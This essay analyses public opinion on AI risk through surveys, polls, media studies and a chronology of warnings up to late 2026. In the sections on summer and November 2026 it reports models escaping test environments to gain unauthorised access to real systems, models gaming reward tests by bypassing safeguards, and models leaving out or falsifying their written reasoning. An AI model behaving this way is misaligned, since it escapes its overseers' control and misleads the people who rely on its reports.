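The psychometric researchers of the 1970s compared hazards as different as swimming and nuclear power. A team at RWTH Aachen University in Germany used the same approach to compare possible developments in AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, December 2024). They surveyed 1,100 people who resembled the German population in age, gender and education, using 71 short statements about the next decade. These ranged from "AI raises living standards" to AI regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

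The researchers averaged the ratings for each statement and compared the averages across the 71 statements. Perceived risk and perceived benefit together explained 96.4% of the variance in overall value, which is how positively Germans rated each development. The standardised coefficients, which show how strongly each rating predicts value with the other held constant, were −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit. Expected likelihood had no significant relation to value or perceived risk. For example, Germans thought it very likely both that AI would drive cars and that criminals would misuse AI, but they rated the misuse the riskiest and worst of all 71 developments.

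This fits poorly with a definition of risk as p × L, because the Germans seem to have left out p, the probability, much as Sunstein's theory of probability neglect predicts. But the question about value asked how people would regard a development if it came true, so they had to ignore its likelihood to answer correctly. The question about risk is ambiguous, because "the risk of this development" could mean the chance of being harmed or the harm the development would do if it happened. Among individuals, though, those who expected more of the developments to happen rated AI as slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.21) and also as slightly more useful.

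So the study is some evidence that survey respondents and regulators mean different things by "risk", but poor evidence that people reason badly about probability. An official who ranks uses of AI by probability times severity may put a use that many people detest near the bottom of the list because it is unlikely, but telling those people it is unlikely gives them no reason to detest it less.

The 96.4% is also less impressive than it sounds. People rated usefulness and overall value one after the other on similar scales, and the two ratings were almost interchangeable across the statements (correlation 0.90). Averaging the ratings across people also removes most of their disagreement.

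### How experts differ from the public

For a companion study, *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave the same statements to 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 19 among experts and 35 among the public, and the average benefit rating was 15 among experts and −5 among the public. Neither group liked the developments overall, though the experts were close to neutral.

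The two groups also weighed risk differently. For the public, perceived risk had about half as much influence on overall value as perceived benefit (coefficients of −0.361 and +0.703). For experts, it had about a third as much (−0.195 and +0.623). Experts saw less risk, and the risk they saw lowered their overall valuation less. Better information might close the gap in perceived risk, but it is hard to see how it would close the gap in weighting, which looks more like the difference in values that Kahan and Slovic accused Sunstein of overlooking.

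Factors other than expertise may explain some of the gap. The experts had a median age of 36.5, against 51 for the public, and older Germans in the public sample saw more risk in AI and less benefit. Nearly four-fifths of the experts were men. People who choose to work on a technology also tend to think well of it. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts and addresses in journals and conference papers. Of the 119 experts, 62 described their knowledge of AI as basic or merely well-informed.

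The groups disagreed particularly about catastrophe. The public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did. The experts thought it was much more likely to improve people's health, but also to favour certain groups of people, so they weren't more optimistic about everything.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pasquini, McClain and colleagues, 2025) also found that experts and the public in the United States differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions. Yet both groups worried more about too little government regulation than about too much, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. An expert who thinks the public exaggerates the danger may still think the government is under-reacting. Experts' numerical forecasts of disaster vary greatly, so the average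 of their attitudes is a weak standard for judging the public's.

### Whether opinion swings

Polls from different pollsters are hard to compare because the questions differ, so the best evidence of change comes from a pollster that repeats its own question. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation, has the longest such series on AI. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 question included an explanation of what AI programs do, according to the published topline (Pew Research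 Center, 2026), but the big rise came later, between two surveys with the same wording.

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The sample for each age group is small enough that chance could explain a few points of these changes, but not all of them.

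Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share choosing "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Adults under 30 changed most, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Quinnipiac University asks a similar question about people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm than good and 38% more good than harm. By March 2026, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, widening the gap from six points to 21 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

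Concern about human extinction from AI seems to have fallen and then risen. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). In November, YouGov's figure was 43%. A year later, it was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults with the same wording, as reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals, from 42% in 2023, but was almost unchanged among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

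| Question, with the share of Americans giving the worried answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55%, then 53% |
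| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov's wording) | – | – | 46%, then 43% | 36% | – | – |

American opinion has moved, but only by 10 or 15 points over a year or more, and most people would probably have given much the same answer each time. The issue-attention cycle, in which concern surges and then subsides, fits the Gallup and extinction figures up to 2025 but not Pew's, where concern never subsided. Nor does it fit the rise in 2026, which came when the public should still have been losing interest. These surveys are mostly a year apart, though, so a six-week panic could have started and ended between them.

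### What changed in September 2026

Pollsters quickly ran surveys after a burst of public warnings about AI in September 2026, some from people who run AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that happening. In Quinnipiac's poll of 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

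Neither of these figures comes with an earlier answer to the same question, so they can't show whether the news has made the public more afraid. Where a poll had asked the same question before, the answers had hardly changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In March, the figures were 55% and 34%. The two-point drop is well within the margin of error.

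Opinion on the pace of AI also appears steady, though the evidence is weaker. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in October, 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was developing too fast. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds offered, so the similar results could be partly coincidence.

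The warnings may still have raised fear of extinction in particular, since people can become more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting chatbots to make their daily lives worse. YouGov's figures for liberals are consistent with that, but they compare 2026 with 2023, and other events in those three years could account for the rise. An annual poll can date a change only roughly, and it cannot separate the effect of a warning from the effects of layoffs, disputes over data centres and an election campaign.

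### Concerned, but about how likely a disaster?

Polls about human extinction have found lower figures than the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll. A few months before Quinnipiac's, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument found that only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race.

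Much of the difference lies in the verbs. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to accept than that it will end the human race. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. Two people might both put the chance of extinction at 1%, yet one says she is very concerned because it is extinction, while the other says he is not because it is 1%. The first answer is sensible on Price's "big bang, low bar" principle. The number of people who say they are concerned is therefore weak evidence of the probabilities they assign, which the break-even rule requires.

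Survey questions about likelihood are hard to interpret because respondents have to decide what "likely" means. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. Since so many gave this answer about aliens, the 44% for AI is probably a large overestimate of the share who seriously expect AI to cause extinction.

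People also worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in mid-September, although most respondents also worried that AI would act on its own to hurt people.

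### Worried users and voters with other priorities

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it.

One explanation is that they don't really believe it, or believe it only when a pollster asks. Another is that voters rank issues by what an election can change. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, and in a University of Pennsylvania survey, about a quarter said Kamala Harris would have done about the same as Donald Trump on regulating it. Voters who see no difference between the parties have little reason to vote on AI, however frightened they are. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take over his route, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything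 I can do to control it". Standard polls can't easily distinguish this resignation from shallow belief. To do that, pollsters would have to ask what people have given up, paid or done because of their fear.

Meanwhile, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question, and that a quarter used them every day. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected it to be good. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI and are also the most pessimistic about it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* suggests that British adults are similar, and reports that half of them use AI every week.

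People can find a tool handy and still dislike what it will do to everyone's jobs, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. But it is some evidence against the idea that familiarity calms people down. In the 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. In the German study, however, people who felt more at home with AI saw slightly less risk in it. Perhaps using AI reassures some people, while others take it up, or read about it, because they already think it is powerful.

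People also worry more about the country than about themselves. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Either optimism bias or an accurate forecast would produce this pattern, because AI could eliminate a lot of jobs while most workers keep theirs.

### Parties and countries

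If cultural cognition is right, Americans should divide over AI along political lines as it becomes a political subject. They had not done so by October 2025, when a survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue and that opinion had changed little since 2022. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Pennsylvania survey, found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the parties were 65 points apart on whether Harris would have done better than Trump on AI, a very large gap, though the smallest on any issue in the survey.

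There are now signs of a political split. YouGov found that conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity in 2023, but by September 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Kahan would expect this, but a simpler explanation is that a Republican president had publicly opposed slowing AI down, and some of his opponents may have been expressing their opinion of him. If so, the gap could narrow or reverse under a Democratic president.

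Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew had asked. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2021 survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Americans, Canadians and Australians mostly expressed worry, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. That was before ChatGPT, and worry has spread since. GZERO Media (2026) reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First, in which just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. That share is much higher than the 6% of American voters who put AI in their top two issues, but those voters were limited to two issues and were asked about this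 year's vote rather than future worries.

The evidence is also thin outside rich countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, 28% of which covered the United States. It found that people's views depend heavily on what the AI is for and how much they trust the institution using it. People tend to welcome AI that helps doctors make diagnoses and to distrust AI used to watch them. A single national figure for "concern about AI" averages over these differences.

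### Stop, slow down or regulate

Poll results on policy depend even more on the choices offered. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in 2025 that 64% of American adults wanted an "immediate pause" on its development until it was proven safe. In September 2026, after the warnings, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. Another 47% chose to slow down. Many people who agree to a pause when a pollster suggests one would probably prefer something milder, since support for a pause is unlikely to have halved while the news was getting worse. CBS News also concluded that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

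When polls offer two options, large majorities choose the more cautious one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted it developed rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In a series of forced choices reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute advocates regulation and chose the alternatives, but its result agrees with those of pollsters who have no such stake. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

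The polls don't show that this is an over-reaction, as critics could claim, or that the government is under-reacting by failing to act on it, as campaigners could claim. They give respondents too little information about benefits and drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question, unlike most, mentioned a drawback, but it didn't say how much slower development would be, what the standards would require or how much harm they would prevent. Respondents would have needed all of that to judge whether the standards were worth having.

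## News coverage and public warnings, 2019 to 2026

Polls suggest that public opinion about AI changes slowly, but people who follow the news often feel that the debate swings between panic and complacency. This impression could come from how much journalists write about the dangers, how favourably they write about AI in general, or what prominent people say. Each can change independently of the others. For example, ten alarming headlines in a week may all report the same person's warning.

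### What content analyses have measured

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts how often different types of AI harm appear in English-language news from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers searched a global news database for 40 keywords about AI, covering January 2022 to October 2024, and were able to download 31,252 articles from 115 sites. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise any harms, and assign each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. On 300 harms that the researchers had also sorted by hand, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

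The model found harms in 12,385 articles, about 40% of those downloaded. So most articles about AI in this period, which included the extinction warnings of 2023, seem to have reported no harm. The true share with harms may be somewhat higher, because the model found effects, good or bad, in 67% of the articles, while the researchers found them in 77% of the sample they read.

Among American articles that reported a harm, 37.3% dealt with damage to jobs, equality, culture or the environment, and 31.1% with malicious use. Only 20.0% dealt with failures and limits of AI systems, the category that includes loss of human control. The share about existential risk was smaller still, because this category also includes complaints about chatbots with weak guardrails. If American outlets reported harms about as often as the other outlets, fewer than a tenth of their articles on AI fell into this category.

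Coverage also varied with an outlet's political leaning. Outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-biased gave more of their coverage to discrimination and toxic content than left-biased ones did (36.1% against 24.9%). In that category, right-biased outlets complained about AI skewed against conservatives, and left-biased ones about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. On system failures, right-biased outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, and left-biased ones about chatbots that lacked a moral compass. These contrasts are rough, because the right-biased group contained only about 460 articles, but they suggest that Americans who read a lot about "AI risk" could come away with quite different worries depending on which outlets they read.

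Allaham and colleagues pooled all 34 months, so their results can neither confirm nor refute a swing. They also missed articles behind paywalls. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did track change over time, but only in discussion of language models and health. It covered 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so. Most mentions of risk concerned inaccurate information, and TikTok videos and Reddit posts seldom mentioned risks. The alarm of 2023 evidently didn't make this discussion more negative, but medicine is one of the uses of AI that people like best, so the tone of coverage may have changed differently for other uses.

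An older study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), covered a much longer period but only one newspaper. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of the *New York Times* and found that discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009. It was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about losing control of AI also grew. Hope and fear can evidently rise together when a subject gets more attention, so a debate that seems to have become more fearful may simply have grown.

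All three studies end before 2025, so the case for a swing in the most recent years depends on what particular people said and how many others noticed.

### GPT-2 and an early charge of hype

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several fluent paragraphs. The company released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, saying that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Headlines said the full model might be too dangerous to release, and many researchers laughed at the idea. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype, spreading fear and making its research impossible to reproduce.

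OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People still cite GPT-2 as the classic false alarm about AI, but it is less clear whether the delay was an over-reaction. The delay did little harm, since other researchers waited nine months at most. It probably prevented little harm either, because two young researchers from Brown University had built their own copy by August with about $50,000 worth of computing. When C and e are both close to zero, the break-even rule gives no clear answer. OpenAI also called the staged release an experiment in how to publish risky work, and such practice may be useful before the real danger arrives.

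### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, left Google to speak freely about the danger. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

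Critics could no longer dismiss the warnings as one company's worry about one unimpressive model. *Nature*'s editorial against "doomsday" talk, published that June, objected to who gained from them. The editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries race to own it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought this portrayal let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price's "big bang, low bar" argument doesn't answer these points, because a risk can be worth discussing even if the people who raise it profit from doing so.

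### Opportunity and competition, 2024 and 2025

Over the next two years many prominent speakers turned from AI's dangers to its benefits and to competition with China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in October 2024 about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. But in May 2025, at a Senate hearing largely about how to stay ahead of China, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

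Eminent people still warned in every one of these years that AI might end in catastrophe, but far fewer people were listening. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. His example shows that a speaker can change what he emphasizes while his estimate of the risk stays the same. In October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, signed by Bengio and Hinton, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril".

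### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026, people warning about AI risk could cite concrete events. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes nationwide protests against data centres in the same month. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

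On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI and the last few months at Anthropic, on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. His main worry, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system automatically improves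 its own abilities.

The post had over 150 million views within about two days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about a million in its first 48 hours. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so far fewer than 150 million people saw it. The three counts also cover different lengths of time, but the gap is still enormous. Forlini (2026) noted in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously, and that friends who never write about technology were asking what to do about the apocalypse.

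Coxon's former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

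These endorsements are good evidence for Coxon's central claim about what people at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence that disaster is likely this decade. Hubinger's figure covers a period extending well beyond 2030, and Coxon said only that people believe AI "could" kill everyone. The figure was also not new. Nolan points out that the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers gave a 10% chance that humans losing control of AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad.

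The best-known dismissal came two days later from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes him telling a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought one well-written post had brought together people's fears of data centres and of change in general. He also thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harms. Michael may well have been right about how the fear spread, but that doesn't settle whether Hubinger's 10% is too high.

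Forlini objected on more practical grounds that Coxon had offered no documents, no examples of managers ignoring a warning and no proposal for a law, so neither the public nor a regulator could do much with what he said. She expected it to cause more anxiety than change.

Lichtenberg asks why this warning spread when similar ones hadn't, and suggests that opposition to data centres, which became a majority view early in 2026, had made people more receptive to it. He also considers an availability cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein described. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was more right than Hinton or Sharma. Other possible explanations include the summer's break-ins and the fact that current employees agreed with someone who had just quit, which was unusual. Because these factors coincided,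 nobody can say which mattered most.

### The company heads call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies should pace their model development. He wrote that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, at seven in the evening. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, although Berkowitz says he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down.

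They asked for less than that letter had. Amodei wanted leading companies to give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, with offices, badges and company laptops, and he wanted democratic governments to help companies coordinate. He accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to admitting evaluators. Altman said progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be. People who called the day an industry panic and people who hoped for a halt both read more into it than the four men had written.

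Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. David Sacks, an investor who had served in Trump's administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the call for a slowdown had been an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

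### How long people paid attention

The figures for Coxon's post allow only a crude estimate of how long the burst of attention lasted. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) put the post at over 115 million views on the day after it appeared, and by the following day it had passed 150 million. Most of those views therefore came in the first day or so, which is normal for a viral post. There seems to be no published weekly count of AI articles for the months that followed. To measure the burst properly, somebody would have to track the share of articles about AI risk in a fixed set of outlets and see how long that share took to fall halfway back to its August level.

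Specialists soon moved on to negotiations. The Center for AI Safety's fortnightly *AI Safety Newsletter* led with Coxon on 15 September, talks between the United States and China on 29 September, and an accord between six AI companies and the White House on 13 October. Its readers were already interested in the subject, so its choice of lead stories is poor evidence of what interested everyone else.

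On 24 November, eleven weeks after Coxon's post, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The celebrity news site TMZ covered the story the same day in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026).

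Mills describes two mechanisms behind the fear. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models increasingly leave reasoning out or write a misleading version of it. Her two dozen sources were anonymous, and their accounts can't show how many of their colleagues agree. But an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years, so the companies had systems well beyond those on sale. Neither company denied the report in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that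 it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

### Hype, capture and interested dismissal

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes the most common accusation against the people giving warnings, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that only dominant companies can afford to follow. The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, just over two weeks before Altman endorsed pacing. Berkowitz adds that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Musk had set a precedent by founding his own AI company in the same month that he signed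 the 2023 letter.

This accusation doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Nor does it fit the leaks to Mills, whose sources feared that their own executives would put profit before safety. Curi and colleagues had talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened in private, which would be unusual if the warnings were just marketing.

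The executives are harder to judge. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale is an expensive way to get publicity, but a company may have other reasons for a delay. Amodei had less to gain from suddenly changing his position, because Anthropic had already asked in June for the option to slow or pause, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. He was also one of the scientists behind GPT-2 in 2019. He has given much the same warning for seven years, so he probably believes it, though he may still prefer rules that suit his company.

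Sacks's dare is an unreliable test of sincerity because some sincere people would fail it. A company may believe that everyone would be safer if all the leading laboratories slowed down, but that slowing down alone would give the lead to a less careful rival. It will ask for a common rule and carry on until it gets one. A company that wants to look responsible without giving anything up will do the same. The details of the rules a company supports are better evidence of its sincerity. Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside Anthropic itself, which is an odd request for a company that only wants to look responsible. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would also help today's leaders stay ahead.

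People who dismiss the warnings also have interests at stake. Michael had led the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI faster and had negotiated with Anthropic until talks collapsed over the safeguards the company wanted on military use. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Michael was therefore not a neutral judge when he mocked a warning from one of the company's former engineers. Meta would also bear some of the cost of any slowdown that Zuckerberg agreed to. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, as with the executives on the other side, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

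Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeats the complaint that *Nature*'s editors made. She argues that presenting people with a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Content analysis can test the part of her claim that concerns the news. Up to October 2024, harms to society and malicious use received considerably more coverage than failures of AI systems, even though the period included both of the 2023 warning letters. Those warnings therefore don't appear to have displaced coverage of present harms. September 2026 may have been different, but local opposition to data centres was already one of the year's biggest AI stories before Coxon posted.

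### Oscillation or bursts?

"Oscillation" is a reasonable word for the debate if it is judged by what the most powerful people in it say. An oscillating debate would keep returning to roughly the same calm and the same alarm, and the public positions of some executives come close to this. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, warned senators against approval rules in 2025 and called for pacing in 2026. Vance's speech in Paris was also a real change from the summits before it.

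It describes the rest of the record poorly, and rising concern with bursts of attention fits better. Each burst of warnings seems to have reached more people than the one before, and each had stronger evidence behind it. OpenAI worried in 2019 about misuse that nobody had yet seen, the 2023 signatories were mostly forecasting, and Coxon's colleagues could point to models that had already broken into real companies. Critics went from laughing at a weak model to arguing about motives and China. Between bursts, Hinton, Bengio and others kept giving the same warning to smaller audiences, and public concern in the polls never fell back to its pre-2023 level.

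The evidence for that pattern is still thin, because there have been only three bursts and people remember the loud episodes better than the quiet months between them. The rise could also reverse. Oscillation would be the better description if a year or two passed without another serious incident, coverage fell back to its 2025 level, and the same executives returned to opposing approval rules.

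## Experiments on what warnings and reassurance do

Coxon's post and the 2023 statements reached many people. Experimenters can find out how a warning affects its readers by choosing at random who sees it, whereas view counts and polls can't show this effect.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Lennard and *Nature*'s editors both proposed versions of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it on 10,800 people in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

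One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In the first study they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up different things. In the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, which are roughly p and L in the break-even rule. The third study used all three scales.

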